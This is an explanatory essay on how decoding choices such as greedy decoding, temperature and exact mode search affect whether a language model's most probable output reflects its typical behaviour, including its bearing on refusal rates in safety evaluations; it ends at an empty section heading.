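# Is a language model's most probable output a fair picture of its dispositions?

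## How does a language model turn probabilities into an answer?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. For any prompt, the model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a separate decoding rule determines which answer the user reads. Many safety tests use a single answer per prompt, produced by choosing the most likely next word every time. To judge whether that answer fairly represents how the model tends to behave, we need to know what the probabilities are and how the decoding rule uses them.

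### From next words to whole texts

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, a vocabulary usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax operation then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final numbers are positive and sum to 1. These numbers are the next-token distribution. In an example from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), "coffee" is the most probable token after "I start a pot of", but every other token in the vocabulary also has some probability.

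The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the tokens before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The end marker counts as a token too, so the product also includes the probability of stopping there. The next-token distributions thus determine a probability for every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 94 possible texts of just 20 tokens.

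The probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Its developers adjust its internal numbers to give the real text as high a probability as they can. A high probability in a base model therefore means that the text resembles what people commonly write. As Aboulalaâ points out, the training objective has no term for whether the text is true.

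An alignment-trained model has had further training that pushes it towards answers its developers prefer. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) name two common methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), and describe the aim as refusing potentially harmful requests without becoming less useful for legitimate ones. The trained model still produces a next-token distribution at every step, but its probabilities have changed and no longer estimate how often people write a given thing.

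### Decoding: from a distribution to a text

A language model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and choosing one token from it is a separate decision. Aboulalaâ therefore advises against the common description of a language model as a device that predicts the next best word.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It involves no randomness, so the same prompt should give the same text each time, though small variations remain in practice. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this consistency as an advantage in work such as formal documents, where varying outputs could cause confusion.

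Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line, so the dart hits it 45% of the time. Repeated token by token, this produces each whole text with the probability given by the chain rule, so Aboulalaâ calls plain sampling the correct choice for studying the model's distribution itself. It is less attractive in a product. If the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on it.

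Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. If p(v) is the probability of token v and T is the temperature, the new probability is

p(v)^(1/T) ÷ [the sum of p(u)^(1/T) over all tokens u]

which amounts to dividing every score by T before the softmax. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the likely tokens gain at the expense of the unlikely ones: with two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers, and after rescaling they stand at about 0.69 and 0.31. Above 1 the distribution flattens. As T approaches 0 the top token takes all the probability, which is why "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding.

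Top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling, removes implausible tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, commonly 0.9 to 0.95, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The set may hold only one or two tokens when they carry nearly all the probability, and it is large when many continuations are plausible. The older top-k method always keeps a fixed number of tokens. Deployed systems often combine temperature with truncation, so users usually read a sample from an altered version of the model's distribution.

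Outside testers can't always choose these settings, so they can't run a greedy test on several widely used commercial models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Google's documentation page for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the same parameters as unsupported, and the system ignores any custom value. In a thread titled *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's community forum, users quote an error message indicating that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. Even where testers can change the settings, developers may advise against greedy decoding. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, the card for an open-weight model, gives a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for the mode in which the model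 reasons before it answers, and tells users not to decode greedily in that mode.

### What a safety evaluation does with the answer

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. It separates capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave or respond in certain ways. Most safety and alignment tests are propensity evaluations.

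In a typical safety test, researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests, collect its answers and have a judge label each one, for example as a refusal or as harmful. They then report the share of prompts that got a harmful answer. The lists are usually short, at 100 to 500 prompts according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). The judge can be a person, but human labels are expensive, so most researchers use another language model. Howard and colleagues took the majority verdict of three such models.

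The judge determines which answers count as the same behaviour, and the standard can vary. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a study of harmful requests posed as multiple-choice questions, scored answers by both a broad standard, which counts any harmful assistance, and a strict one, which also requires executable steps or information that makes the harm substantially easier. Two judges given the same task can also disagree. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers and found discrepancies of up to 25% for particular attacks.

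Most of these tests use one answer per prompt. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single output per example as typical of evaluations in general. Beyer and colleagues call greedy decoding the dominant setup in research on model robustness. They describe it as convenient and deterministic, but unlike the sampling that chatbots use.

Cost is one reason evaluators use greedy answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) put 313 harmful requests to each model and collected one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers per request. That comes to 313 greedy answers and 3.13 million sampled answers per model, all of which a judge has to label. Few outside evaluators can pay for that many samples, but they don't need so many. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends several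 trials per item, as many as the budget sensibly allows.

The other reason for greedy decoding is repeatability. If two laboratories test the same model greedily, they should get nearly the same score, and random sampling can't explain a difference between two models. *When Choices Become Risks* set the temperature to 0 wherever it could "to reduce sampling variance". This makes sense if the variance is noise around the behaviour being measured, but if the variance is part of that behaviour, greedy decoding removes some of what the test was meant to measure.

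Some researchers go further and treat the greedy answer as the model's real position. Howard and colleagues write of a model's "own greedy decision" to refuse, and designed their method to carry that decision over to answers sampled at high temperature. This is reasonable as engineering, since a product needs some fixed baseline, but it doesn't settle whether the greedy answer is the model's real position.

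### The greedy text, the mode and the commonest behaviour

The greedy text, the most probable answer and what the model does most often can all differ, though they are easy to confuse.

The most probable whole text is the mode of the distribution. Greedy decoding is often used to approximate it, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes, but this can fail because the most probable first token may lead only to less probable texts. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a fictional model that is asked for the shortest name of a US president. Greedy decoding returns "James" because "Ja" is the most probable first token, although the most probable complete answer is "John". Finding the mode with certainty would require searching an exponentially large set of texts, which Josifoski and colleagues call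 intractable. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one, which gets closer to the mode but doesn't guarantee finding it.

Safety researchers usually want to know whether the model refuses or complies, not exactly how it words its answer. Refusing and complying are each a kind of behaviour, a group of texts that count as the same act. The chance that a sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour is called the per-prompt rate, and it equals the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in the group.

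An invented example shows how far the three can differ. Suppose a user sends an alignment-trained model a borderline request, and every answer the model could give begins with one of four tokens.

| First token | Probability | What the answers do | How the probability divides among wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.34 | refuse | four wordings: 0.10, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 |
| Sure | 0.23 | comply | many wordings, none above 0.05 |
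| While | 0.22 | answer in part | one wording at 0.198, the others share 0.022 |
| Here | 0.21 | comply | many wordings, none above 0.05 |

Greedy decoding compares the four first tokens and picks "I". Every continuation of "I" is a refusal, so the greedy output is too. If the four wordings first differ at the second token, the greedy output is the wording with probability 0.10.

The mode, or most probable complete output, is a partial answer that begins with "While". The model starts with "While" with probability 0.22 and then continues with one particular wording nine times out of ten, so the whole text has probability 0.22 × 0.9 = 0.198, almost twice that of the greedy output. Greedy decoding never reaches it because "While" is only the third most probable first token.

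The most common behaviour is compliance, with a probability of 0.23 + 0.21 = 0.44. Of a hundred sampled answers, about 44 should comply, 34 refuse and 22 answer in part, but a greedy test would record this prompt as a refusal.

Greedy decoding produces a refusal here only because the probability of compliance is split between two openings. If the model began all its compliant answers with "Sure", that token would have a probability of 0.44 and the greedy answer would comply, even though the total probability of compliance would be unchanged. The greedy result therefore depends partly on how uniform the opening words of each behaviour are. Real models can begin their refusals very uniformly. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, began with "I'm sorry, but I". A stock opening like this concentrates the probability of refusal on one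 first token, while compliant answers may start in many ways.

Decoding settings can also change which behaviour is most common. At a temperature of 0.5, the first-token probabilities in the example become about 0.44 for "I", 0.20 for "Sure", 0.19 for "While" and 0.17 for "Here". This makes refusal the most common behaviour at 0.44, while compliance drops to 0.37. At a temperature of 0.2, refusals make up about three quarters of the answers. Top-p truncation at 0.9 would not change the first-token probabilities, but at 0.75 it would remove "Here" and also make refusal the most common behaviour. A per-prompt rate therefore means little without the decoding settings used to produce it.

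The result also depends on how the judge classifies partial answers. The model would comply 66% of the time if they counted as compliance, but refuse 56% of the time if they counted as refusals. Its most common behaviour would change from compliance to refusal, even though its distribution stayed the same.

The greedy text, the mode and the most common behaviour can also agree. If "I" had a probability of 0.97 and its four wordings divided it in the same proportions, all three would be refusals. They can differ only when the model spreads its probability over several kinds of answer, and how often that happens on real safety prompts has to be measured.

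A model's dispositions on a prompt can be described in three ways. The narrowest is the mode, the single most probable text, which greedy decoding searches for but may not find. The typical set contains the texts whose probability per token is close to what the distribution's entropy (its average surprise) predicts. Together these texts hold almost all the probability, so they show what the model ordinarily writes. The full distribution gives the probability of every possible answer, including rare ones, which can matter a good deal in safety work. If a harmful kind of answer has a per-prompt rate of 1 in 10,000 and a million people send the prompt, about a hundred of them will receive it.

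## Why can the most probable text be unlike almost everything a model writes?

The most probable text is more likely than any other single text. But a model can write an enormous number of other texts, and together they can account for almost all the probability. The same is true of sequences of flips of a biased coin, where the numbers are easy to check.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence, or mode, is all heads, because heads is likelier on every toss. Most people would still be surprised to see it, because they expect about 60 heads.

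| Heads in the string | Probability of one such string | Number of such strings | Probability of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 80 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.00001 |
| 70 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.010 |
| 60 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.081 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.010 |

Any particular string with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable than the string of all heads, because a head is 1.5 times as probable as a tail and 1.5⁴⁰ is about 11 million. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such strings and only one string of all heads. Strings with 50 to 70 heads together account for about 97% of the probability.

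The most probable result therefore depends on whether we count exact sequences or group them into kinds. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, but the most probable number of heads is 60, which is what a person tossing the coin should expect. A safety tester who sorts answers into refusals and compliance is grouping them into kinds. A model's most common kind of behaviour can be a good summary of the model even when its most probable wording is a very bad one.

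### The typical set

A result with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. For this coin, that is 0.74 bits for heads and 1.32 bits for tails. The entropy H is the average surprise, 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 0.97 bits per toss. The typical set contains every string of length n whose own surprise per toss is within a chosen tolerance ε of the entropy:

| −(1/n) × log₂ P(w₁, …, wₙ) − H | < ε

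With a tolerance of 0.06 bits, the typical set for 100 tosses contains exactly the strings with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads string has only 0.74 bits of surprise per toss. To include it, we would have to widen the tolerance to just over 0.234 bits, and the set would then contain every string with 20 or more heads.

The typical set is useful because of a theorem called the asymptotic equipartition property. Whatever tolerance we choose, the probability that a sampled string falls in the set approaches 1 as the string gets longer. This is because taking the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so the first term in the formula is an average over tosses, and by the law of large numbers it settles near H. After 1,000 tosses, for example, the chance of getting fewer than 500 or more than 700 heads is below one in a billion. For long strings, the set holds roughly 2 to the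 power of nH strings, each with a probability of roughly 2 to the power of −nH. "Equipartition" refers to this nearly equal division of probability.

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. If we draw 100 independent numbers from a standard bell curve and treat them as a point in 100-dimensional space, the probability density is highest at the origin, where every number is zero. But more than 99% of such points lie between 8 and 12 units from the origin, because the region near the origin has so little volume.

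The effect is weaker with few dimensions, so for text the problem arises as length grows. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, a post on a statistics blog, finds that for a bell curve in 10 dimensions, a typical set covering 97% of draws still includes the mode. Similarly, ten heads in ten tosses has a probability of about 0.6%, which is unusual but not astonishing. If a test accepts only a single-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the greedy answer is both the mode and the answer the model gives most often.

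### What carries over to language models

The classical theorem assumes that the text's source is stationary and ergodic. In a stationary source, the odds of the next token depend on the preceding tokens but not on the position in the text. In an ergodic source, one long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole. Language models fail at least the second condition. Meister and colleagues point out that a model can't produce anything else after its end marker. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) state in *LLM Probability Concentration* that text generation by language models is neither stationary nor ergodic.

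There may be no single entropy to compare every text with, because a model might have very few likely next words once it has begun a stock refusal but many at every step of a short story.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, solve this by comparing each text with its own benchmark. They compute the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at every step, given the text so far, and average these entropies. They prove that, for any fixed margin, the probability that a sampled text's surprise per token differs from its benchmark by more than that margin approaches zero as the text gets longer.

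Yang and colleagues give a simpler version of the proof. At each step, they subtract the entropy from the surprise of the token the model drew. This difference averages zero whatever the earlier text was, because entropy is by definition the average surprise. The differences at separate steps are therefore uncorrelated, so their variances add. If each variance is at most C, the variance of the average difference over n tokens is at most C/n. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, then implies that the average difference is ε or more from zero with probability at most C/(nε²).

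That bound is too loose to guarantee anything about an answer of ordinary length. Yang and colleagues set C at (2M)², where M is the largest log-probability the computer's number format allows. Taking their example of M = 32 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound drops below 1 only after about 410,000 tokens. The experiments are more reassuring. Mudireddy and colleagues sampled texts of up to 10,240 tokens from two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the surprise per token stayed within two standard deviations of the benchmark in every text they plotted. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an alignment-trained model, Yang and colleagues saw the spread shrink rapidly within the first ten tokens.

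Greedy text is never above its benchmark, because the most probable token at any step has a surprise no greater than the average. The gap is 0.23 bits per token for the coin, but only about 0.07 bits when the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. So a greedy answer can be typical if the model is nearly certain at every step, and Yang and colleagues found that alignment training makes models considerably more certain.

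Mudireddy and colleagues also describe a toy model with two tokens that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 at every step. The benchmark is 0.47 bits per token for every string. The most probable string repeats one token to the end, with only 0.15 bits of surprise per token, while a typical string switches tokens about once every ten steps. The toy model's probabilities are correct by definition, so the repetition doesn't come from an error in the model.

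A text can also be unlike a model's usual output because it is too probable. For Llama 3.1 8B, excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had a surprise several standard deviations below the benchmark, which Mudireddy and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorised the books. In the *Alice* excerpt, the model gave the book's next token a probability of about 99% on average. At that rate, a sample would be expected to depart from the book after about 100 tokens, and its chance of matching the book for 100 tokens would be about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100). Greedy decoding would follow the book for as long as the book's next token was the most probable one. A tester who saw only the greedy output could conclude that the model recites the passage, even though most samples would depart from it.

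### Does typicality explain good writing?

Meister and colleagues wanted a stricter condition that would also describe human writing. A text can be in the typical set even if it contains an extremely surprising token, because only the average counts and very predictable tokens can offset it. Their locally typical set requires the surprise of every token to be within ε of the entropy at that step. They hypothesise that human text tends to belong to this set because people avoid words that carry far too much or too little information. When they measured human-written text with trained models, the differences between surprise and entropy clustered around zero.

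Locally typical sampling applies the idea to decoding. At each step it ranks the tokens by how close their surprise is to the entropy, keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and samples from those. This can remove the most probable token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is about 4.5 bits, the top token has a surprise of 1.3 bits, and each of the others has 6.6. The others are closer to the entropy, so with a total of 0.5 the method keeps fifty of them and drops the top token.

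The gains in quality were small. In story writing with a version of GPT-2, locally typical sampling got average human ratings of 4.13 and 4.15 at two settings. Plain sampling got 4.13 and the human-written stories got 4.12, with a standard error of 0.02 for each figure. Locally typical sampling produced less repetition than some settings of top-p and top-k truncation, but plain sampling produced even less.

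There is somewhat better evidence that people dislike text that is too probable. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) collected human ratings of more than 3,000 summaries and stories. Texts whose total surprise was within one standard deviation of the model's entropy scored significantly higher on average than those outside that range, and the worst-rated texts tended to be far too probable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and its models, GPT-2 and BART, predate today's chatbots.

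Whether this hypothesis about human writing is right doesn't matter much for the question of dispositions, because plain sampling represents the model's distribution by construction, even when the text is bad. Some of the very long samples in the experiments by Mudireddy and colleagues were ungrammatical and repetitive, but their surprise still matched the benchmark.

### Is the typical set the right set?

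The most detailed criticism of typicality comes from research on image models. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles, though it never seems to generate house numbers. Some researchers explained this by saying that the pictures of house numbers lie outside the typical set. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject that explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

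One argument from Zhang and colleagues is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If each digit in a long string of ones and zeros is a one with probability 0.75, the typical set contains strings with about 75% ones and leaves out the string of all ones. Replacing a single typical string with the all-ones string, which is more probable, gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The original set differs only in that its members have nearly equal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why this should decide which strings belong.

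When the most probable text lies outside the typical set, it is still more probable than any single typical text, so it isn't impossible for the model or foreign to it. It is unrepresentative because it is only one text with a tiny probability, and nearly all the others may lack its features.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, that the model's probabilities are wrong. A true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs should give house numbers no probability. In their example of how small the error can be, a million correct items share the probability equally. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 incorrect items, each incorrect item becomes slightly more probable than each correct one. The average log-probability of the correct items drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, so ordinary measures of model quality would barely change.

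Both explanations can be true of a language model. Its mode can be unrepresentative without any error, as with the coin and the repeating toy model, and a small error can make a stranger output the most probable. But a safety tester wants to know how the model behaves, not how well it matches human text, so behaviour that makes up 1% of the model's output by mistake still counts as 1%. With or without error, a behaviour's single most probable example doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

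### Lowering the temperature doesn't lead to the mode

Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately, which is different from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. So it doesn't necessarily move the model gradually towards its most probable texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call a version of the belief that it does a common misconception.

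To sharpen whole texts, we raise the probability of each complete text to a power α greater than 1 and rescale once, so that all the results sum to 1. The outcome is known as the power distribution:

P(text)^α ÷ [the sum of P(u)^α over all texts u]

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α raises the token probabilities to the same power, but rescales at every step:

P(text)^α ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here Zₜ is the sum of all the next-token probabilities at step t after raising each to the power α. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two distributions match only if the product of the Zₜ values is the same for every text. This holds for the coin, because its odds never change. In a language model, Zₜ is close to 1 where one token dominates and much smaller where the probability is spread over many tokens. Temperature sampling therefore divides by a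 smaller number when a text passes through uncertain steps. This favours openings that lead to many different completions, while the power distribution favours openings that lead to a few highly probable ones.

The borderline request from the previous section, with its four refusal wordings and one dominant partial answer, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each compliant wording has a probability of 0.01 and the remaining partial answers are individually negligible. With α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, the rates are:

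| How the answer is drawn | Refuses | Complies | Answers in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 34% | 44% | 22% |
| Temperature 0.5 at each token | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| Whole texts sharpened with α = 2 | 40% | 6% | 54% |

The same model's most common behaviour is different under each method. Compliance almost disappears when we sharpen whole texts, because its probability is spread over many wordings. If we raise α further, only the mode remains, which is the partial answer. Lowering the token temperature to 0 leaves only the greedy text, which is a refusal.

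Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the ordinary token-level method "myopic". According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), raising the temperature can even reduce the entropy of whole texts, the opposite of the intended effect. This can happen when the most likely first token leads to the most varied continuations, because a higher temperature makes the model choose other first tokens more often.

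Sampling exactly from the power distribution is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a draft. Their program picks a random point in the draft, has the model write a new continuation from there, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with plain sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with this method.

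So more probable texts can be better, at least when a problem has a definite right answer. The best results came at an intermediate value, α = 4, and Karan and Du note that maximising probability isn't necessarily best for reasoning. For open-ended writing, *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) found that rescaling once over whole texts produced less coherent and more repetitive writing than rescaling at each step. Neither finding means the sharpened distribution is a better record of the model's ordinary behaviour. On the mathematics problems, a tester who reported only the sharpened score would miss that the model fails about half the time under plain sampling.

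### What each view leaves out

The mode is a single wording, so it does not show how many other wordings are possible or what behaviour they contain. Its probability does not indicate, even roughly, how often the model behaves in that way. In the example above, the most probable partial answer accounts for nearly all partial answers, while the most probable compliant answer accounts for about a fortieth of compliant answers.

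The typical set includes those other wordings, but membership depends only on probability per token, not on content, so a harmful text can belong to it even when harmful texts are rare. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, and the first token determines which it does. Each answer then continues for 200 tokens with an average surprise and entropy of 1 bit per token. The first token of a compliant answer has a surprise of 6.6 bits, but spread over 201 tokens this puts the answer only 0.03 bits per token above its benchmark. That is within the tolerance of 0.06 used for the coin, so the compliant answer is in the typical set, as is the refusal. The one improbable token affects the average even less in longer answers.

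Entropy also doesn't measure how different the possible continuations are. Yang and colleagues describe a step at which one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other, at 0.01, leads to a very different continuation. The effective number of choices is about 1, just as it would be if the rare continuation were harmless. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that for any test that reduces a sample to one number, such as its probability, there are different distributions that the test can't distinguish.

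The full distribution includes the rare answers and their probabilities, but nobody can list it, so testers have to sample. Separate answers to the same prompt are independent draws, like coin tosses, even though the tokens within each answer are not. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) applies typicality to whole collections of sampled texts, and proves that for common types of language model the chance of an atypical collection shrinks exponentially as the collection grows. In a large enough sample, each kind of behaviour therefore appears at close to its rate for that prompt. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers will usually be missing from a sample of 100, and a judge has to recognise it when it does appear.

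## What do the most probable outputs of real models look like?

For several real language models, the most probable output is often an empty text, in which the model writes only its end marker. Greedy decoding never returned this output in translation tests, so researchers learned how common it was only when they found a way to compute the most probable output exactly.

### Searching for the exact mode

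No program can check every possible translation, but Stahlberg and Byrne's paper on neural machine translation (NMT), *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), describes a way to skip nearly all of them. Each new token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so the probability can only fall as the text grows. In an example from Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), a program that has found a complete text with a probability of 1 in 5,000 can discard every unfinished text whose probability is already lower, along with all its continuations.

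The program starts with the translation that beam search finds and uses its probability as the initial threshold. It then searches the tree of possible translations depth-first, following one branch as far as it can before going back to the last fork and trying the next. When it finds a complete translation with a higher probability, it raises the threshold to that probability. At every step it tries the end marker before any other token, because a finished translation often raises the threshold early and lets the program discard more unfinished ones. When no unfinished translation remains above the threshold, the most probable translation found is certain to be the mode.

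Suppose the bar is 0.0002 and the end marker has a probability of 0.0004 at the first step. The empty translation then raises the bar to 0.0004. An opening whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.03 has a probability of 0.0003, so the program drops it without checking any of its continuations.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, applied the method to models with 7 billion parameters by storing fewer intermediate results. MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the field's name for decoding that looks for the most probable output. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extended exact search to find several top-ranked translations instead of only the most probable one.

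### Empty modes

Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. They scored each method with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Decoding method | Failed to find the mode | Empty outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
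| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The usual search methods produced decent translations because they failed to find the mode, the model's most probable output. Even a beam search that kept 100 partial translations at each step missed it for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the model needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they consider highly unsatisfactory. For almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens, the mode was an empty translation. A larger and better translation model still had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences.

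Yoshida and colleagues found the same problem in other kinds of models. They tested MarianMT, a Chinese-to-English translation model, and a version of GPT-2 that writes the last sentence of a five-sentence story. They also gave 1,000 instructions each to LLaMA, a base model, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty output |
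|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | 4 to 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA 7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca 7B | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco 7B | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

For most of the instructions, LLaMA's single most probable answer was an empty one, even though an empty answer would appear, on average, only once in thousands of samples.

The LLaMA models had other degenerate modes. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a phrase copied from it. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a tag meaning "no output". When Yoshida blocked the empty output and searched LLaMA again, 17.2% of the modes were a typesetting command that closes a block of computer code.

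Most of the remaining modes were good answers, but the results depended heavily on the type of request. When Alpaca was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its mode was 151 tokens taken word for word from the preamble. When it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its mode was empty. The recitation has only one correct answer, whereas the probability of a good paragraph is divided among an enormous number of acceptable versions.

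These figures come from old models, so the percentages don't carry over to the chatbots of 2026. The LLaMA models date from 2023, and even then Yoshida and colleagues lacked the resources to search the largest public models. Exact search also needs the probability of every token at every step, which outsiders can get only from open-weight models.

Alignment training may have made a model's most probable output more likely to be a good one, because it makes answers less varied. When a model writes nearly the same thing every time, its most probable output is more likely to resemble its usual good answers. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 20 times for a sonnet about language processing, and 18 of the sonnets began with "Upon".

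Showing that a particular long answer isn't the mode is much easier than finding the mode. Suppose a greedy answer has 300 tokens and an average surprise of half a bit per token, which is very predictable text. Its probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If the end marker has a higher probability than that at the first step, the empty output is more probable than the whole answer. The mode could still be some other short text, but the long greedy answers in a safety test are unlikely to be modes.

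### A faulty model or a poor summary?

Stahlberg and Byrne argued that if a model gives its highest probability to an empty translation, it has failed to learn that a translation must convey the content of the original.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the practice of judging a model by its most probable output. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence. On sentences similar to the training data, the samples were close to human translations in length, whereas a general bias towards short translations would have made them too short as well. The samples also matched the human statistics of words and word order fairly well. Beam search outputs were usually shorter and further from the human statistics.

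Empty translations were rare among the samples. Depending on the language pair, between 7.2% and 29.1% of these sentences had at least one empty translation in 1,000 samples, and those that did had about 1.2 on average.

The models spread probability over a very large number of translations. For sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations among the 1,000 samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average. For the Sinhala and Nepali models on less familiar text, they covered less than 1%, and for most sentences translated into English, all 1,000 samples were different. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translations have so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary".

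They don't claim that a random sample makes a good translation. On the less familiar text, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search scored 28.6. They recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar to the others on average. An empty translation shares almost nothing with the others, so its average similarity should be very low. With 30 samples, this method scored 28.8, about the same as beam search. Like beam search, it returns a single text, but it chooses that text based on what the model commonly writes.

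The low probability of the most probable output explains why it is unrepresentative, but not why it is so often degenerate. The most probable of a million good translations would also have a very low probability, and it would still be a good translation.

Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, looked for the stage at which the true distribution's most probable sequences, its modes, get lost. They built a miniature language with a vocabulary of seven tokens and at most ten tokens per sequence, which gives about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to compute every probability. They compared the true distribution with a data set drawn from it, a small neural network trained on that data, and the sequences a decoding method returned. Their measure, the mode recovery cost, is the number of top-ranked sequences we must take from a later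 stage to include a given number of top-ranked sequences from an earlier one. If we need the model's top 900 sequences to include the true top 200, the cost is 900.

Some of the loss occurred before any training, because a limited data set doesn't rank sequences in the same order as its source. The loss was greatest when the true distribution combined regular patterns with random exceptions, which Kulikov and colleagues consider the most realistic case. The trained network then did even worse at recovering the true modes. We can't infer from a miniature language how large these losses are in a real model, but the experiment makes it hard to attribute them entirely to either training or decoding.

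### How a rare output becomes the mode

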